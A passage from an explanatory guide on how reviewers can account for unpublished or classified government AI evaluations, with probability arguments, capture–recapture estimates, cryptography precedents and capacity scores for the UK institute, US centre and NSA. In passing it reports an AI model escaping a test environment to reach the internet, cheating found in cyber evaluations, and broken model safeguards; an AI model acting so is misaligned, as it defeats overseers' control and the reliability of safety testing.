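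For the American centre, a reviewer should use separate values of p for Chinese and American models, and sometimes for separate findings within one report. NIST published two reports in July 2026, so the reported order did not reduce the chance of a published report on Chinese models to zero. The chance of a dedicated report on American models was already low, so the order could hardly have lowered it much. In August, Khanna complained to the Commerce Secretary that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His letter quotes the AI Action Plan as telling the centre to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials some discretion. The omission seems to have begun before the halt, since NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from May 1, covers capabilities and cost but not censorship.

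The starting probability that the work exists also matters. A president has publicly ordered the NSA's benchmark, so a reviewer might reasonably start at 90% instead of 50%. If the work would have a 5% chance of being published, finding no publication lowers that figure only to just under 90%.

In the cases so far, a lack of publications has made a secret programme less likely or barely changed its probability. It can also make secret work more likely if people used to publish on the subject and then stopped. Allied physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War, and Galison says in an interview with Cohen that the missing articles "told the Germans a lot". The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the same gap in 1942 and wrote to Stalin about it. Galison argues in his essay that the ban still worked in one important respect, because German scientists went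 on struggling with heavy water and didn't learn that graphite was much more useful for slowing neutrons.

The formula needs one change to cover such cases, because an institute with nothing to hide will not always be silent. Suppose an institute that publishes biology results every year skips a year, and that it would do so 90% of the time after an alarming result and 30% of the time after an ordinary one. If the probability of an alarming result was 50% beforehand, the skipped year raises it to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. But if an order has stopped all the institute's reports, it would be silent in both cases and the probability stays at 50%. A reviewer therefore needs to know about halts before treating a sudden silence as a warning.

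### Estimating overlooked work with capture–recapture

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake can catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A reviewer can do the same with two searches for a body's publications. If the first search finds a items, the second finds b, and m items appear in both, the estimated total is:

a × b ÷ m

Suppose one person searches the body's website and finds 20 publications. A second person searches libraries and preprint servers and finds 15, of which 10 were also on the first list. The first search caught 10 of the second searcher's 15 items, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of everything, then its 20 items are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 30:

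20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two searchers found 25 different items and missed an estimated five. This estimate is rough because the lists are so short. A common correction for small samples gives a total of 29.5, with a 95% range of about 25 to 36, so the searchers may have missed anywhere from zero to 11 items.

The method assumes that the searches are independent, that every item is about equally easy to find, and that the searchers match the lists correctly. Independence fails most often. If both people start from the body's press releases, they will find the same well-publicised items. If their lists shared 14 items instead of 10, the estimated total would be about 21, the number they had already found, and they could wrongly conclude that they had missed nothing.

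A reviewer can't use this method to compare the American centre's reports with developers' reports, because the two lists cover different groups of models. Since the start of 2025, all of the centre's reports have been mainly about Chinese models. The developers' accounts come from American companies, including OpenAI, which wrote in September 2025 that the centre had been evaluating its models for more than a year. An American company's system card was unlikely to describe a test that the centre ran on DeepSeek. The lists don't overlap, so the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no estimate.

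Capture–recapture can't estimate the amount of classified work, however thorough the searchers are, because neither of them can find any of it. If the body of work in the example also included 100 classified reports, the two lists would still hold 20 and 15 items, with 10 in common, and the formula would still give 30. The estimate would be the same for any number of classified reports.

Some confidential tests appear on lists because a developer can choose to disclose them, but others have almost no chance of appearing, so the formula will tend to give too low a total. A reviewer who uses it should call the result an estimate of *findable* work and report it separately from the bounds, which also cover unpublished evaluations.

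### Galison's estimate of the classified literature

Galison concluded that the classified literature was roughly five to ten times larger than the open literature that reaches libraries, though he admitted that nobody knew how many classified documents there were. His figures come from around 2001 and cover every subject, from weapons to troop movements, so they are not an estimate for AI. They are still worth checking because people tend to repeat numbers like "five to ten times" without the assumptions behind them.

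Galison's estimate relies on several comparisons. One compares the growth of classified material with that of Harvard's libraries. US officials classified material about 33 million times in 2001, which at ten pages each is 330 million pages. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages in a year, so the ratio is about 5.5 to 1. Another compares the four million Americans who held security clearances with the 500,000 who were college professors, a ratio of 8 to 1.

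Galison's third comparison, of total holdings, doesn't support the conclusion. He puts the pages classified since 1978 at about 8 billion, or 4 billion if the yearly number had grown steadily from zero. The Library of Congress held about 7.5 billion pages, so the two collections were roughly the same size. He also estimates holdings from the cost of keeping documents secure, but his arithmetic seems wrong. At $0.30 per document per year, the $5.5 billion the government spent would cover about 18 billion documents. At ten pages each, that is about 180 billion pages, while Galison gives 7.5 billion.

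The growth comparison also depends on the assumed length of a document. Galison used ten pages, a figure from an Energy Department analysis, instead of an earlier official estimate of three. At three pages per document, the total falls from 330 million pages to 99 million, less than twice what Harvard added.

A bigger problem is that page counts are a poor measure of knowledge. More than 99% of the 33 million classification actions were derivative, meaning that someone used already classified information in a new document. A hundred memos that mention one secret count as a hundred classified documents. The number of clearance holders is also a poor measure, because it includes guards and clerks who write no research.

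Galison's estimate is a good reason to think that classified documents are not rare. But a reviewer can't estimate the number of classified reports on AI weapons evaluations by multiplying the number of public papers by five, because the AI testers are a small group and nobody has published a count of their classified reports.

### When secret research was ahead

People who worry about hidden work often want to know whether it is better than published work, and estimating how much of it exists does little to answer that. Cryptography has the best-known precedents, because governments and universities worked on the same problems and some of the secret work later became public.

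In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient can decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and the RSA method followed a year later, but Britain's GCHQ had developed the idea earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* credits James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson with the earlier work and notes that GCHQ did not officially disclose it until 1997. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that Ellis traced his inspiration to an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had the idea that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line to drown out the signal for an eavesdropper.

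GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers only in 2016, when its director gave a speech at MIT. Judging by those papers, GCHQ had the basic idea of public-key cryptography about six years before Diffie and Hellman proposed it publicly, but it apparently made little use of the idea in that time. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which GCHQ isn't known to have invented.

The gap between secret and public knowledge was longer for differential cryptanalysis, at about 16 years. An attacker using this method encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as the cipher scrambles them. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented it publicly in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the Data Encryption Standard at IBM, revealed that the designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the cipher to resist it. After discussions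 with the NSA, IBM had kept quiet because explaining the design would have revealed a powerful attack on other ciphers.

The design itself, including the cipher's lookup tables, had been public since the 1970s. The tables made the cipher stronger against an attack that its critics didn't know about. Some critics correctly saw signs of hidden work in the design, but they suspected that the NSA had tampered with the tables to make the cipher weaker.

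The Clipper chip is a counterexample. The Clinton administration announced it in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed the system and classified its cipher. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators could use to recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with the block. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype and reported in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until one passed, because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The receiving device would then accept the call, but investigators couldn't decrypt it.

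Blaze did this without seeing the secret cipher. The NSA may have known about the weakness and accepted it, since officials played down its practical importance at the time. Either way, an outsider showed just over a year after the announcement that secrecy and expertise hadn't produced a system that did its job.

Three cases aren't enough to estimate how often secret research is ahead of public research. Agencies also have more reason to release a success than a project that failed or duplicated a published paper. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* suggests that GCHQ's director may have released the papers partly to reaffirm the agency's credentials. To estimate a rate, a historian would also need records of the failures, which hardly anyone releases or looks for.

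### How far the precedents apply to AI

Ellis needed little more than pencil, paper and time to have his idea, whereas today's AI models need enormous amounts of computing power and private companies build them. A small testing unit like the American centre can't secretly be six years ahead of the companies whose models it borrows. If governments are ahead, their lead is more likely to be in what they know about threats, in tests nobody else has, or in their access to unreleased models.

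Some public evidence suggests that government evaluators have an advantage in tests. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about level with American models that were two months old. NIST reports that the American centre's tests, some of them private, put it level with one that was eight months old. On one private software test, V4 Pro scored 44%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. NIST says the centre committed to its tests in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad. An outsider with only the developer's figures would have overrated the model.

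Findings about AI can also become public in more ways than Ellis's papers could. GCHQ had no reason to tell a company what it had learned. Government testers who break an AI model's safeguards usually want the developer to fix them, so they have to explain the problem to the developer, which can then publish it, as Anthropic did with the attacks on its classifiers. The government's testing partners also publish findings. FedScoop reports that Scale AI ran the chemistry benchmark it had built with the American centre on roughly 30 models, which often identified that a question could have harmful uses and answered it anyway.

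IBM, a private firm with a commercial product, kept a discovery to itself for years after talking to the NSA, which should worry anyone who relies on companies to publish. AI developers have chosen to be open so far, but they might withhold findings for similar reasons, especially if they want government contracts or early notice of software flaws.

Blaze's discovery also has modern parallels, because outsiders can test a model once it is released. NIST mentions no escape from a test environment in the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3. In August, according to Khanna's letter, an outside researcher reported that the model had escaped from one and reached the open internet. The governments may have seen something similar and left it out, or they may have missed it. Outsiders can run their own tests on open-weight models like Kimi K3, so they don't need to find out which.

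Galison describes a distinction made by classification officials that helps in judging how long a government's lead might last. *Objective* secrets are facts that anyone could work out with enough effort and the right question, such as the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases. *Subjective* secrets are arbitrary and changeable, such as the date of an attack. Whether a released model can exploit a browser flaw is an objective secret, and outsiders can often find the answer within weeks of getting access. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is closer to a subjective secret. Officials chose it and can change it, so outsiders cannot discover the exact figure through testing.

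A government's lead in understanding a particular model probably lasts only until the model is public and someone tests it well. Its lead in knowing which steps actually stop people from making a weapon could last much longer, because outsiders have few safe or legal ways to find out.

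## Judging government capacity and writing it into a review

Bounds on hidden results don't measure how much testing a government body is able to do. Counting its publications can also mislead, because a body may publish little despite testing a lot, or the reverse.

Raconteur, a business magazine, noted that AISI had published detailed tests of only two models but had evaluated 22 anonymised ones, with 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and carry out illicit tasks. Counting only named reports would give AISI two and the NSA zero, even if NSA staff were running the classified benchmark every day.

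New bodies cause the opposite mistake, because they can have a name, a budget and press coverage before they have opened, as two recent examples did. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, plus up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reported that further details were still to come, but its opening summary described the credits as a £200 million investment. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that the same Budget included £40 million to establish a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Even after the lab opens, it may not belong in a count of evaluations, because its stated job is to use AI to detect and track biological threats.

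### Seven things to score separately

It's more informative to score the parts of a body's capacity one by one, say from 0 (none) to 3 (strong):

| What to score | Evidence that supports a score | Evidence that is easy to overrate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | Headcount in official accounts; named specialists; recent departures | Job advertisements |
| Money | A budget or accounts for a stated year | A headline sum with no period |
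| Computing power | Chips or hours set aside for the body | The cost of a national supercomputer that it shares |
| Access to models | Dates and model versions in reports or system cards | A signed agreement |
| Authority | The text of a law or order | An official's description of the body's role |
| Independence | Who appoints the head, controls the budget and clears reports | The word "independent" on a website |
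| Ability to act on findings | A fix that the developer confirms, or a decision that officials changed | Briefings and meetings |

Reviews need to allow a score of "unknown", which means anything from 0 to 3 unless evidence rules out part of that range. Reviewers who enter 0 instead are treating secrecy as a sign of weak capacity. They would also have no evidence for entering the midpoint.

Separate scores matter because a body can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The US centre, for example, had access to Anthropic's model but little ability to act on what it found. It seems to have tested the model in June 2026, days before the export-control directive took it offline, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision.

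### Checking the money and the headcount

The Associated Press estimates that the British budget is about eight times the American one, while Transformer estimates that it is almost six times. Official figures explain most of the gap. The British science department's research plan, DSIT (2025), allotted AISI £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate £60 million is about $80 million.

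On the American side, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the total to $15 million. The two ratios then come out as:

£60 million ÷ $10 million ≈ 80 ÷ 10 = 8

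£66 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 89 ÷ 15 = 5.9

Either ratio is defensible, provided the reviewer says which year and which money it covers.

Both figures may soon be out of date. In October the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI without saying over what period. If that comes on top of the planned £60 million a year and covers three years, AISI will have about £100 million a year, or 13 times the US centre's $10 million. If it all arrives in one year, AISI's budget that year will be 24 times the US centre's. In the US, a House bill would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that.

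The British figures are also plans. DSIT described them as a guide that would not necessarily match its spending, and said AISI's allocation was meant to maintain current operations. A reviewer would need the accounts to find out what AISI spent, and may need those of more than one department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has dissolved DSIT and that AISI will move to the Cabinet Office.

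The department's latest annual report, DSIT (2026), puts AISI's technical staff at just over 100, a figure AISI has also used on its own site and which excludes the policy and operations teams. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times the US centre's staff, but gives no number for either. The US centre has a few dozen technical staff at most if that comparison covers only technical staff, but it could have more people if the comparison covers everyone, so its headcount is best given as a range.

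### The UK institute, the US centre and the NSA compared

The scores below are judgements, and another reviewer could reasonably set several of them a point higher or lower. The NSA column covers only the agency's testing of AI models.

| | UK institute | US centre | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | 3 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Money | 3 | 1 | Unknown (0–3) |
| Computing power | 2–3 | 1–3 | Unknown (0–3) |
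| Access to models | 2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Authority | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Independence | 1 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Ability to act on findings | 2 | 1 | Unknown (0–3) |
| Total | 13–14 | 6–10 | 5–18 |

The US centre gets up to 2 for staff despite its size because, according to Transformer, people widely think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It employs Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, but it has lost staff this year.

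AISI claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing power. That figure covers programmes it shares with other users, so the table allows for uncertainty about how much AISI can use. The US centre ran at least one Chinese model on its own cloud servers, which rules out a score of 0 but does little to narrow the score further.

Both civilian bodies depend on developers' consent for early access, which is not secure enough for a score of 3. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The testing followed several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers about retaining access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. AI minister Kanishka Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement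 is permanent.

The US centre's independence is the most disputed entry. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. The CNA report cited a current White House official, so the two accounts seem to have different sources and support each other reasonably well. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, in which case the centre would become less independent but more able to act on its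 findings.

AISI is also close to its own government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away. Slow scheduling weakens one of the few outside checks on AISI, though it isn't political interference. A more generous reviewer might still give AISI a 2 because it has published its own failures.

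The NSA gets 2 for authority because its director decides the threshold but can't block a release. It can test any model sold to the public, so its access score is at least 1. Its independence score is low because it sets and applies the standard without outside validation.

On ability to act, developers have confirmed fixing flaws that each civilian body found. Transformer reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. The centre may have reported some vulnerabilities confidentially, so this is only moderate evidence of a difference between it and AISI.

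If every uncertain value is set low, AISI scores 13, the US centre 6 and the NSA 5. If every one is set high, the NSA scores 18, AISI 14 and the US centre 10. So the public evidence supports ranking AISI above the US centre, but the NSA could rank anywhere from first to last. Scoring the NSA's unknowns as 0 would put it last mainly because it is the most secretive of the three.

The totals also give all seven scores equal weight. This has little effect on the comparison between AISI and the US centre, because the centre could overtake AISI only if computing power counted for more than four times as much as each other item and every uncertain value favoured the centre. The weighting matters much more for the NSA, because readers who care mainly about authority would rank it differently from readers who care mainly about independence.

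Totals are useful for this kind of check, but a review should print only the separate scores and say which domain they cover. The order gives the NSA a role in cyber testing, so its authority score would be lower in a table about biology.

### Does unpublished work count as progress?

Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that close collaboration with developers let them share information to reduce risks. If a developer fixes a flaw, its users are safer even if no one publishes a paper about it. A private warning can also reach officials in time for them to act.

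*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report how a model performs both with and without its safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. When security rules out full publication, it proposes that developers give the detailed methods and results to government bodies, which can verify them independently. On this view, confidential evidence is valuable if somebody competent can check it.

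The case against is that a field advances when people can check, reuse and build on each other's work, which secrecy prevents. The same paper shows how secrecy can mislead outsiders. Bowen and colleagues concluded from the public record that government testers mostly saw models with their safeguards on. A year later, NIST reported that developers frequently gave the US centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The practice may have changed in between or been common all along, and researchers deciding what to recommend had no way to find out.

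IBM's secret work on the Data Encryption Standard supports both sides of the argument over whether secret work counts as progress. It protected everyone who used the cipher, but academic cryptographers had to rediscover for themselves the attack it guarded against, so it made users safer without advancing the field.

A review can avoid the argument by recording separately whether the work reduced a risk and whether it added to shared knowledge. The US centre's discovery of flaws in ChatGPT Agent counts as both, because OpenAI confirmed the fixes and described the problem. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, counts mainly as shared knowledge. For a classified benchmark score, the reviewer should enter "none" for shared knowledge and "unknown" for risk reduction, at least until someone confirms that the score led to a fix or changed a decision. An agency's praise for itself shouldn't count.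 For example, DSIT's annual report called AISI the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research, but the permanent secretary who wrote that was also responsible for AISI.

### What funders and job-seekers can do with this

A funder who sees few public papers on a subject has to decide whether to pay for more without knowing what governments have already done. The funder doesn't need an exact answer. Suppose, with invented values, that a public biology test is worth 10 if no government has one and 4 if a government does, since outsiders could still use the public version. Another project is worth 6 either way. If p is the probability that a government already has such a test, the biology grant is worth:

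10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p

This is more than 6 when p is below two-thirds. The cut-off would drop to 40% if the public test would be worthless once a government had its own. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason to avoid a subject when the grant would produce something outsiders can use, such as a method or trained testers.

Funders can also ask AISI staff whether a proposal would duplicate existing work. AISI makes grants to outside researchers, so its staff need some view of which work is worth paying for. They may be able to answer even if they can't reveal the results of the existing work.

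People choosing careers face a similar problem, because a government tester may work on unreleased models and see a developer fix a flaw within days, but have nothing to show a future employer. This matters more for someone who plans to return to a university than for a security specialist whose next employer also has a clearance system. Governments do seem to need testers. Kratsios told a House committee that specialists in testing could easily earn more in private companies, and that he wanted the US centre to recruit them for "tours of duty". GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes Wallich, who works at the Constellation Institute and helped train more than 400 civil servants. He thinks public bodies' investment and staffing in AI safety aren't growing as fast as private AI development.

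The length of a team's publication list doesn't prove that a job there is good or bad. An applicant would do better to ask who approves publication, how much computing power the team has, and whether staff see models before release. The answers will probably vary between teams in the same agency. Applicants could also ask about stability, since the US centre lost two directors in 2026.

### Making hidden work easier to see

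Some remedies would reveal much more than others, and the costs differ too.

Publishing aggregate counts is probably the easiest way to disclose more. A total of completed evaluations supplies only the denominator of the disclosure ratio, so a count of findings would be much more useful. If NIST announced that 12 of its first 40 evaluations had found weak safeguards, reviewers could replace the range of 5% to 92.5% with a single figure, 30%, and NIST wouldn't have to name a model. The main danger is that readers could identify companies from small counts. If a body tested only one biology model in a year, readers might guess which one it was, so the body could combine several years. It would also have to define what counts as one evaluation, or it could raise its total by splitting one exercise into five.

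With delayed release, a body publishes the full report once the developer has fixed the flaws or replaced the model. Readers would learn more from this than from any count, but someone has to review each document first, which is a lot of work for a small office. Some information, such as the steps towards a weapon, doesn't become harmless with age, and a report on a model that everyone has stopped using doesn't help a funder much. Delay therefore suits tests of safeguards better than tests of weapons knowledge. It works best if the body commits to a date in advance, since readers can then draw conclusions if the date passes without a report.

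Cleared reviewers could read the secret records and publish a short judgement of whether the tests were sound, without revealing scores. But clearances take time, and readers would have to trust both the reviewers and the agency that vets their summary. The reviewers could help by publishing the questions they set out to answer and saying whether the agency had cut anything. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists paper proposes as assessors could do this work, if their contracts let them publish.

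A clearinghouse for evaluations would collect results from several agencies and developers in a common format and give different people different levels of access. Testers could spot duplicated work and conflicting results. Some demand for common standards already exists. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the differences between British and American testing. The public might see only an index listing the body, domain, date and status of each test, similar to a Vaughn index but available without a lawsuit. The drawbacks are serious, though. A single store of dangerous results would attract spies, and developers might share less if they couldn't control who read their results.

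Privacy-preserving tests are meant for cases where a developer doesn't want to hand over its model and a tester doesn't want to hand over its questions. In one design, each side loads its part into a sealed computing environment that runs the test and releases only what both have agreed to, such as a score. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the US centre partnered with the non-profit OpenMined in March to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. The partnership is not evidence that such a test already works on a leading model.

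Sealed testing, if it works, would let an outside researcher rerun a government test without seeing the questions. It would take extra engineering and computing power, and a test that released only scores would hide problems like the cheating AISI found in its cyber evaluations. Sealed testing also wouldn't help if officials classified the scores.

Counts of findings by domain are the best place to start, because a government body could publish them from records it already has. The counts wouldn't show whether the tests were any good, so reviewers with security clearance would be the most useful addition.

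### Writing the coverage statement

A review should have a coverage statement that tells readers what its compilers looked for and how far they got. For each government body, the compilers can work through these steps:

1. Name the body, including its former names, and list the places searched and the date.
2. List what it has published, and keep this separate from what it says it has completed.
3. Give the likely reasons for any absence, such as the review's scope, a missed venue, confidentiality or classification. If the reason is unclear, say so.
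4. State the level of evidence for each piece of work: ordered, funded, carried out, or result known.
5. Give bounds on the unpublished findings if there is a total to calculate them from, and otherwise write "unknown".
6. Say what new evidence would change the entry.

The date matters because even official pages become outdated. On October 12, 2026, the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of the science department that Burnham had dissolved.

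An entry for the US centre might read:

> **US centre (CAISSI; formerly CAISI and the US AI Safety Institute).** We searched NIST's website, press reports and developers' accounts up to November 24, 2026, but not contract awards or job advertisements. By May 5, 2026, NIST had reported more than 40 completed evaluations and published five reports. It has published two more since, the latest on July 23. We know the results only from those seven reports and from some findings that developers disclosed. The other results are probably missing because of agreements with developers, a reported order in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments, and the lack of a permanent director. If we take the May total as 40, the share of those evaluations that reported weak safeguards could be anywhere from 5% to 92.5%. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan. We don't know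 its headcount or computing power. A new total, a report on an American model, the text of the order or a new budget would change this entry.

The entry is short enough for a field review, and a reader can see which parts come from NIST and which from press reports. Compilers with less space can still avoid the worst errors by wording single sentences carefully:

| Faulty sentence | What is wrong | Corrected sentence |
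|---|---|---|
| "The NSA does no AI safety testing." | It treats silence as inactivity | "The NSA has published no evaluations of general-purpose models. The president ordered a classified cyber benchmark in June 2026, but we don't know whether the NSA has used it." |
| "The White House has classified the US centre's results." | It confuses a reported order to stop publishing with legal classification | "Officials reportedly told the US centre in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments. It published two in July." |
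| "Britain spends £180 million a year on testing AI models." | It adds a sum with no stated period to a yearly budget, and counts all of AISI's work as testing | "The UK planned to give AISI £60 million in 2026/27. In October 2026 it announced another £120 million without saying over what period." |
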